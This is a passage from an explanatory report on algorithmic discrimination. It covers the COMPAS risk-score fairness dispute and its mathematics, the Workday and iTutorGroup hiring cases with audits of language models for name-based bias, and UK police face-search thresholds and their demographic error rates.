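| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged (score of 5 or more) | 2,174 | 854 |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

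The disparity in false positives remained at a higher threshold than 5, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

Longer criminal records could explain part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of having been flagged by COMPAS were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. This doesn't prove that the software penalises race as such, because the score also uses information she left out, such as drug use and criminal associates.

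ProPublica counted wrong predictions. Its figures don't show how many of the 805 Black defendants stayed in jail because a judge believed the score, so the harm is much less certain than the error rates.

### Why both sides can be right

Northpointe's defence rests on the fourth row of the table. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black people and 59% of white people were arrested again, so a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed this for every threshold from 5 upwards and found the score approximately calibrated. She then showed how the two sides' numbers depend on each other:

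FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

The formula follows from counting defendants. If 1,000 defendants have a base rate of 0.5, 500 of them reoffend. With an FNR of 0.35, the score correctly flags 65% of those 500, or 325. With a PPV of 0.6, these 325 are 60% of everyone flagged, so about 217 others are flagged wrongly. They make up about 43% of the 500 people who don't reoffend, and this share is the false positive rate. If the base rate is 0.4 and the PPV and FNR stay the same, the score correctly flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 people who don't reoffend. The false positive rate falls to about 29% because fewer people are wrongly flagged and more people don't reoffend.

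If flagged defendants reoffend at the same rate in two groups with different base rates of reoffending, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the score makes no mistakes. COMPAS therefore could not have passed both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's in Broward County, where the base rates were 51% and 39%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without using a threshold. They asked for three things at once: the score should be calibrated in each group, people who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who won't. Treat the scores as probabilities, and write x for the average score of people who won't reoffend and y for that of people who will. Calibration implies that a group's average score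 equals its base rate:

(1−p)x + py = p, which is the same as (1−p)x = p(1−y)

If y is less than 1, then p/(1−p) must equal x/(1−y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, the base rates must be equal too. If y is 1, then x must be 0, which means perfect prediction. A score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must also come close to one of these two exceptions. The result applies equally to a judge who estimates the risk without software.

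Broward County could lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping the meaning of a flag the same for both groups, but it would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let a flag mean different risks for different groups, for example by using a different threshold for each. But a judge who knows this has a reason to treat the two groups differently. Officials in Amsterdam faced a similar choice when they tried to build a fair welfare model.

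The proofs show that a calibrated score couldn't avoid a gap in error rates, but using such a score where a flag can lead to someone losing their freedom was still a choice. The proofs therefore don't absolve COMPAS, though they are sometimes read that way. Chouldechova calculated the effect of always giving flagged defendants a longer penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were twelve months, then at Broward's rates, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve on average over two and a half months more than white defendants who don't reoffend.

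### What the arrest records leave out

This arithmetic assumes the base rates are accurate, but ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, and police do not catch everyone. American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. Some of the people counted as wrongly flagged in the table probably committed another crime.

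The problem is worse if police catch one group more often. Two groups might each have a reoffending rate of exactly 40%. If police patrol the first group's streets heavily and arrest three quarters of its reoffenders, but only half of the second group's, the recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. With the same PPV and FNR as before, the formula gives false positive rates of about 19% and 11%, although the groups behave identically. An auditor who checks the score against later arrests will still find that it is calibrated, because the same policing affected both the predictions and the arrests used to test them. Optum's health-care score likewise passed its checks by predicting cost.

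No one knows how much of the gap between 51% and 39% in Broward County comes from policing. ProPublica's records can't show this because they include only crimes that led to an arrest or a charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, which courts record whether or not police were nearby. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it is of little use to a judge worried about violence.

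### Are judges any better?

Defenders of risk scores say that COMPAS should be compared with the alternative, a human judge who also makes mistakes and may also be prejudiced, rather than with a perfect predictor. They are right, but the comparison is hard to make because nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released, just as nobody can know whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid their loans.

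Jon Kleinberg, who proved the impossibility theorem with two colleagues, also worked on the best-known study in favour of algorithms, published in 2018. Courts had assigned bail cases to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the defendants they released to estimate what those jailed by stricter judges might have done. In simulations, the researchers' own model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant missing a court date. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who summarise the study, add that Rambachan's later analysis of the same data supported the model less fully. It found that at least 20% of judges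 make systematic mistakes, but whether an algorithm should replace all their decisions depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

An experiment by Dressel and Farid, also from 2018, seemed to suggest otherwise. They showed short descriptions of Broward defendants to 400 people recruited online, who predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But the participants had been told after every guess whether it was right, and judges rarely get such feedback. Only 11% of the defendants were arrested for violent crime. When predicting these arrests, people without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%, but predicting that nobody would be arrested would also have been right 89% of the time. To avoid this problem, Lin and colleagues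 used other data to compare how people and an established risk tool ranked defendants by risk, and the tool still did better. The half of defendants whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, while the tool's riskiest half included 74%.

The best evidence on judges comes from a randomised trial. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county was testing a different tool from COMPAS, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on their age and criminal history. In a random half of the hearings, the judge saw a recommendation based on the PSA, either to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature. Seeing the recommendation didn't reduce the share of wrong decisions. Always following it would have led to worse decisions than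 the judge made alone, because more people who would have caused no trouble would have faced cash bail. A large language model that the researchers tried in the judge's place also did worse.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and his co-authors simulated a model they had built for the purpose, while Dane County used a simple points system with a cautious threshold. A good algorithm could probably beat many judges at predicting who will miss court, but that doesn't show that the scores courts buy can do so. COMPAS has not been tested in a trial like Dane County's.

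### What judges do with the scores

*Algorithmic fairness*, a paper from August 2025, describes judges and parole boards as increasingly reliant on risk scores over the past decade. Most tools in use are still old-fashioned statistical formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine-learning system in use in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Judges often go against the algorithm's advice. In Dane County, a judge who had not seen the PSA's recommendation disagreed with it in 30% of cases, and one who had seen it still went against it in about 25%. In Virginia, which introduced a score to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from it to be more lenient towards younger people, and that their departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The score's influence also faded over time, the opposite of what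 one would expect from automation bias. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of judges, who paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, made better predictions than the algorithm when they overruled it. The less successful judges tended to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. The sample included only 62 judges, so these findings are suggestive at best.

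Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies that found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Does statistical fairness matter?

Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the whole dispute over error rates is about the wrong question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he argues that fairness belongs to the entire system of people, rules and software that makes a decision, and that the software's statistics alone show little about what happens to anyone.

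His best example is Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after the state introduced a risk score for bail. The gap came from how judges responded to the score rather than from the score itself, so an audit of the score's error rates would not have revealed it. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in response to the score than judges in racially mixed cities, while Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release.

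Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Jailing people for what they might do is objectionable even when error rates are equal across races. He cites a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents feared jail so much that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people that dangerous.

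The argument is a persuasive warning against approving a system because it passed a bias audit, but a weaker reason to stop measuring error rates. Narayanan accepts that unequal error rates can be a symptom of discrimination, and that ProPublica's numbers moved the public in a way that complaints about legal procedure rarely do. How much the error rates matter also depends on how freely people can depart from the score. In Dane County, a judge made the decision and often overruled the PSA. Where a flag leads automatically to a penalty, Chouldechova's calculation applies directly, and a group with a higher false positive rate is wrongly penalized at a higher rate.

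## Hiring software: inherited, alleged and programmed discrimination

Employers who receive thousands of applications use software to decide which ones a recruiter reads first, or reads at all. Three American cases show different ways such software can disadvantage applicants. Amazon's experimental résumé ranker learned from the company's past applicants to mark women down, which Amazon had not intended. Applicants accuse Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, of screening people out by race, age and disability, which the company denies. The tutoring company iTutorGroup allegedly set its software to reject all applicants above a certain age.

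### Amazon's résumé ranker

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported Amazon's experiment in October 2018, relying on five people who knew about it. Starting in 2014, a team built models that rated applicants from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were unfair to women. The models gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

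The data came from a decade in which Amazon had tended to hire men, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. Barocas and Selbst had warned the employment commission about this problem and had mentioned women's colleges specifically. Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending words but could not be sure that they wouldn't use other signs of gender. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, doubt that anyone can remove all such signs, since even word choice can reveal who wrote a résumé. Removing them can also hurt applicants by hiding achievements that a recruiter might want to know about, such as captaining a chess club.

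Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the models often recommended unqualified people. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. No outsider has examined the models, and nobody has identified a woman who was denied a job because of them. The case is good evidence that a model can learn an employer's hiring habits, but it does little to show that the tool harmed anyone.

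### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to a Reuters report that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) relayed in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race.

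Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, so Mobley had to show that Workday, a software supplier, was one of these. Judge Rita Lin decided in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. Employers had plausibly handed over a job that their own staff used to do, rejecting some applicants and moving others forward. Lin limited this theory by explaining that a spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to sort applicants by age and ignored everyone above a cut-off, because the program only follows the employer's instructions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator,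 supported the agent theory in a brief, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, which left only disparate impact.

In its order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes two of the tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs say that the second, Workday Assessment Connector, learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. If so, it could repeat Amazon's mistake at many companies. Workday says that the connector only links employers to other firms' AI.

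The order of 16 May 2025 let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. This step, called preliminary certification of a collective, required little more than plausible allegations from the plaintiffs. The collective covers those who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI must also have either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

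Workday objected that employers can switch the AI features on or off, and that Mobley and the others were not qualified for every job they had applied for. It added that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so notices could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older people is the same question for everyone in the group. Applicants who want the court to stop the practice need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job.

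Workday's main defence has changed little. It told Fortune (2025) that its "AI recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions". It said the tools compare qualifications with the job's requirements and are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. Leaving out those traits is a weak defence against disparate impact, since Optum's health-care score also left out race and was still biased. The claim that the tools don't make the decisions is a stronger defence, but Lin's theory covers software that takes part in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone on its own.

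In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts had decided the opposite, so a higher court may disagree with her (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability or illness, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she also allowed claims under California law by people who had applied for jobs outside the state, because she found the company's California headquarters a sufficient connection.

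In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and would not give an opinion on causation. Its last argument is that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

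The comparison between employers is Workday's best argument so far, but it is not conclusive. The two sets of employers may have offered different jobs, and a tool could lower older people's chances without changing what most of them experience. A long run of rejections is also weak evidence of discrimination. Figures cited by the plaintiffs for 2024 imply about one job offer for every 13 applications through Workday. Even without discrimination, someone with a 2% chance of an offer each time would have about a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. Settling the question would require rejection rates by age and race, with and without the software, which neither side has published.

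### iTutorGroup's age limit

iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In a complaint filed in May 2022, the EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the regulator, more than 200 qualified Americans lost their chance this way. One of them applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview.

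The company denied the allegations and settled in August 2023 for $365,000. No court ruled on the facts, but the two applications are strong evidence because they differed in only one detail. The alleged rule was a pair of age limits, one for each sex, and needed no artificial intelligence. It is much better evidence of intent than any statistical gap because somebody had to choose the limits.

A single applicant could expose such a crude rule, but Mobley's lawyers have spent more than three years trying to find out how Workday's tools treat older people. An employer could hide an age limit by filtering on graduation year instead. In the 2025 order, Lin suggested using graduation year to work out which applicants were over 40.

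### Intent, effect and the federal retreat

The iTutorGroup complaint alleged disparate treatment, for which the law allows very few defenses. In a disparate-impact case like Mobley's, the plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that the practice caused it. If the case is about age, the employer can usually defend the practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It need not show that the job requires the practice, which makes age cases harder to win than those about race or sex.

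Knowingly using a biased tool does not fit neatly into this scheme. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured military veterans, nearly all of them men, for government jobs. It held that discriminatory intent means choosing a rule because it harms a group, not merely despite the harm. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have applied the same idea to employers. If Amazon had kept its ranker to save money after discovering its bias against women, a female applicant might have struggled to prove intent. She would probably have had to rely on disparate impact, which is therefore the main legal protection against people who knowingly tolerate a bias.

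The federal government has largely stopped enforcing that protection. According to Wilson and Caliskan, the EEOC told employers in 2022 that they remained responsible for discrimination by AI, but this guidance disappeared in January 2025, when Donald Trump took office. In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as low a priority as possible. He argued that employers who fear liability will discriminate by balancing their workforces by race. That is a real risk if employers only adjust their numbers, but they can also remove the faulty requirement or choose a better label. By the end of September 2025, the EEOC, which had supported Mobley's lawsuit a year earlier, was closing its remaining complaints that rested on disparate impact alone.

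An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private lawsuits like Mobley's continue. But few rejected applicants can afford to find out how a supplier's software works, and the regulator could have investigated for them. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They accuse the federal government of falsely calling civil rights protections illegal, and insist that disparate impact remains enforceable under federal and state law. They add that looking at effects can uncover well-disguised intentional discrimination, which is the best answer to the masking problem. The guidance creates no new rights, so its value depends on how many cases these states bring.

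Some states have gone further. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Which names language models favour

Because suppliers rarely let outsiders test their products, researchers have tested the language models on which such products can be built. They usually give a model the same résumé under different names. Wilson and Caliskan did this at the University of Washington in 2024 with 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and three models: E5-Mistral-7b-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. These are embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. If r is the vector of a résumé and j that of a job description, their similarity is

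cos(r, j) = (r · j) / (|r| |j|).

The researchers ranked the résumés by this number and selected the top 10% for each job. A name at the top of a résumé slightly changes r, which can move a candidate into or out of the top 10%. The researchers ran 27 tests for race and 27 for gender, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. When the researchers compared Black men's names directly with white men's, the white men's names did better every time.

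These percentages count the tests in which one group had a clear advantage. They don't mean that a model chose the white candidate 85% of the time, since a small but consistent advantage could produce the same result. The white names were about five and a half times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. The researchers chose the names to reflect the American population, but some of the white names' advantage may have come from familiarity rather than race.

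Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, got quite different results. They gave 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one typically Black and one typically white, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. They tested for gender bias with 48,048 pairs and 13 models. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured white or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female names.

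| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | no clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured white or male names. The largest race gap in the other direction was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest gaps in the table, Gemini's for race and Gemma's for gender, could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

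Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained the old prejudice out of their models, overshot, and have since moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but their only evidence of the old prejudice is one model from 2023, and they did not test what caused the change. Such training could also explain part of the disagreement with Wilson and Caliskan, because developers train chat models to avoid offensive answers and have less reason to train models that only produce vectors this way. The tasks also differed. A ranking has to put one candidate first, while a model that answers "yes" or "no" can accept both.

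The importance of a gap of two or three percentage points depends on the overall acceptance rate. If a model accepts 50% of one group and 47% of another, the second group's rate is 94% of the first's, well above the four-fifths threshold that American agencies use. If it accepts 10% and 7%, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which Gao and colleagues cite, a gap of about 3.2 points meant that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names.

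*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had names with identical ones that had none. A Gemini model scored one underqualified résumé lower whenever it had a Black, Hispanic or white name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified one higher when it had either a man's or a woman's name. A test that compared only Black and white names could miss such effects. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can matter as much as the applicant's group.

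The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that language models favour white men, or that they now favour Black women. An employer needs to test the model it uses with its own instructions and job advertisements, and repeat the test after every update. A preference for Black names is not a legal defence, because the law protects applicants of every race.

### People who copied a biased recommender

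In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection human review offers in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 90% figure given earlier for people who copied a biased AI comes from this experiment.

The 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring tasks for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each task they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the work histories they compared were about equally good. Names and memberships, such as membership in an Asian student union, indicated race. Each participant compared white candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates.

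The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set how biased it was. Each participant worked without recommendations, with neutral ones, with moderately biased ones and with severely biased ones. The moderate bias matched that of real language models. For well-paid jobs, for instance, the AI favoured white over Black candidates 83.5% of the time. With severe bias, it recommended every candidate from one racial group and none from the other. Some participants saw a bias that matched American stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse.

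Neutral recommendations did not change the racial balance of people's choices, but when the AI was biased, their choices closely followed the bias in either direction. According to HR Dive, the 90% figure comes from the tasks with severe bias. Experience with hiring or AI made no measurable difference. People who thought the recommendations were poor were more likely to resist them, but did not always do so. When participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, they were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

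The candidates were equally good, so the participants, like police officers comparing similar faces, had little reason to reject the AI's suggestions. They would probably have resisted more if it had passed over an obviously better candidate, and professional recruiters with more time may also resist more. Kaya's study of a working recruitment platform found that recruiters' lists were fairer than the AI's. But employers often have many applicants of similar quality, and a biased tie-breaker can exclude a group from interviews without anyone noticing a bad decision.

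This makes an exemption in New York City's law on hiring software hard to defend. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to have these tools audited for bias, but Wilson and Caliskan point out that firms do not have to disclose the results if people make the decisions alongside the AI. Firms decide for themselves whether the exemption applies to them.

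## Police face search in Britain and the United States

Police in Britain and the United States use face recognition software to identify people in photographs, such as stills from security cameras. The software lists the closest matches from a database of known faces. In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that their national system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month because forces were getting fewer leads. In the United States, several people have gone to jail after a false match, and not all of those cases point to racial bias.

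### How a search works

British police forces search the Police National Database, a shared intelligence system with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports in its *Summary* (2025) that they run around 25,000 searches a month. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. Software from the company Cognitec scores how closely each custody photograph resembles it and returns a ranked list of candidates. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any convincing match to the investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting on it.

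The threshold is the lowest score at which a photograph can appear on the list. Without one, the software always suggests somebody, because some face in the database is always the most similar. Suppose a camera films a burglar whom the police have never arrested, and the closest custody photograph, of a stranger, scores 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the stranger becomes a possible match. With a threshold of 0.85, the list is empty. But the higher threshold would also hide a burglar who is in the database if a blurred picture of him scores only 0.83 against his own custody photograph. (These scores are invented.)

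Many people in the database have no conviction. Wilding (2026) recounts in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that a judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. Nine years later, the government's biometrics commissioner found that forces were still keeping most custody photographs indefinitely. Meanwhile, police searches rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after a software upgrade.

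### What earlier tests had found

Researchers had warned about racial bias in face software for years. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one of them misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The study made the problem widely known, but it did not test how well software finds a person in a database.

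In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms. It found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred, a result that CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) also summarises. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data affects these rates.

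Greater accuracy has not removed the gaps between demographic groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio compares two extreme groups, so it overstates the difference between typical people. CaraComp sells face comparison software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

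### The test of the British system

In the winter of 2023, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software that police use. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and teenage police cadets. Some imitated custody photographs, while others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The test database held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

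The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose own custody-style photograph was in the database, and another 3,914 with that photograph removed, so that any match had to be wrong. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It was almost perfect in these searches whatever the person's ethnicity, and the bias appeared in the searches with the photograph removed.

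The table converts the laboratory's percentages into counts. The "right person" column shows how many of 1,000 searches for someone in the database find that person. The other columns show how many of 1,000 searches for someone not in the database return at least one wrong candidate.

| Threshold | Right person, all groups | Wrong match, all groups | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
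| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

At a threshold of 0.8, photographs of Black women led to a wrong match in 9.9% of searches. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so an audit that looked at race alone would have missed that Black women were affected far more than Black men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

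Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but it also lost 71 correct matches per 1,000 searches. At 0.9, the software found 979 of every 1,000 Asian people in the database, but only 913 white people and 869 Black people. Among Black men, it found 830. A stricter threshold therefore protects Black people from false suspicion but makes the software worse at finding Black suspects. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, since it kept most of the correct matches and produced too few false matches for the laboratory to reliably measure differences between groups.

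The ratios between groups are less reliable than the gaps. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had almost a hundred times the false positive rate of white women (9.9% against 0.1%), but the rate for white women corresponds to about one wrong match in 800 searches. A second would have halved the ratio. A lower threshold can also reduce the ratio while increasing the harm. At 0.7, Black women's rate was less than five times that of white women, but the gap had grown from 98 wrong matches per 1,000 searches to 567.

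The rates in real investigations could be considerably higher than those in the table. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, while security cameras often produce dark or blurred ones. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives a stranger's face many more chances to pass the threshold.

### Who gets the false match

A false match can lead the police to investigate the person whose custody photograph the software wrongly suggested. It does not directly affect the person in the probe image. The laboratory found that most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe. The high false match rate for Black women therefore mainly affects other Black women, and only those with a photograph in the database. The database can include people who were arrested by mistake years ago and whose pictures the police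 never deleted.

The mix of people police search for also affects who gets falsely matched. The laboratory calculated who would be the top candidate in searches for people not in the database, at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for each combination of ethnicity and sex, 37% of the wrong top candidates would be Black women and 4% would be white men. If searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, 9% would be Black women and 29% would be white men. The laboratory concluded that this mix can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

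The algorithm's bias still matters. The next table compares each group's share of the arrests the laboratory used with its share of wrong top candidates.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Even if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, Asian men would appear as wrong top candidates nearly four times as often as their share of searches would suggest, and Black women about nine times as often. If police also arrest some groups too readily, as the arrest records behind criminal risk scores may reflect, the two biases add up.

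### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

The laboratory's report became public in December 2025, but police chiefs had known its main findings for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey describe the chiefs' response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces. After learning of the bias in September 2024, the council ordered forces to raise the threshold for a possible match. The share of searches that returned one fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a "once effective tactic" now gave them little of use, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

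In 1,000 searches, that is a fall from 560 possible matches to 140. The published percentages don't show how many of the missing 420 would have pointed to the right person. If most of them were wrong, police lost little. But photographs from real cases may be so poor that even correct matches get low scores, and then the higher threshold would have screened out many culprits. Police could find out by checking, in a sample of solved cases, whether the higher threshold would have removed the culprit from the list.

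A possible match does not establish a person's identity, and figures from Scotland suggest that few searches produce useful results. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, about 2%. The total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, so the success rate for the Police National Database alone may differ.

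The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. According to the Home Office summary, the rate of correct matches at the police's setting is over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. False positives clearly differed between groups at those thresholds. The summary also describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but the main circumstance is that the person in the photograph is not in the database, which is unlikely to be rare.

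This is a well-documented case of police knowingly using a biased algorithm. The documents show that police chiefs were warned of the bias on a known date, had the power to act, and tried a fairer setting but then gave it up. The documents don't show that anyone wanted to harm Black people or women. The chiefs wanted more leads and accepted the bias to get them, assuming that officers would catch the mistakes.

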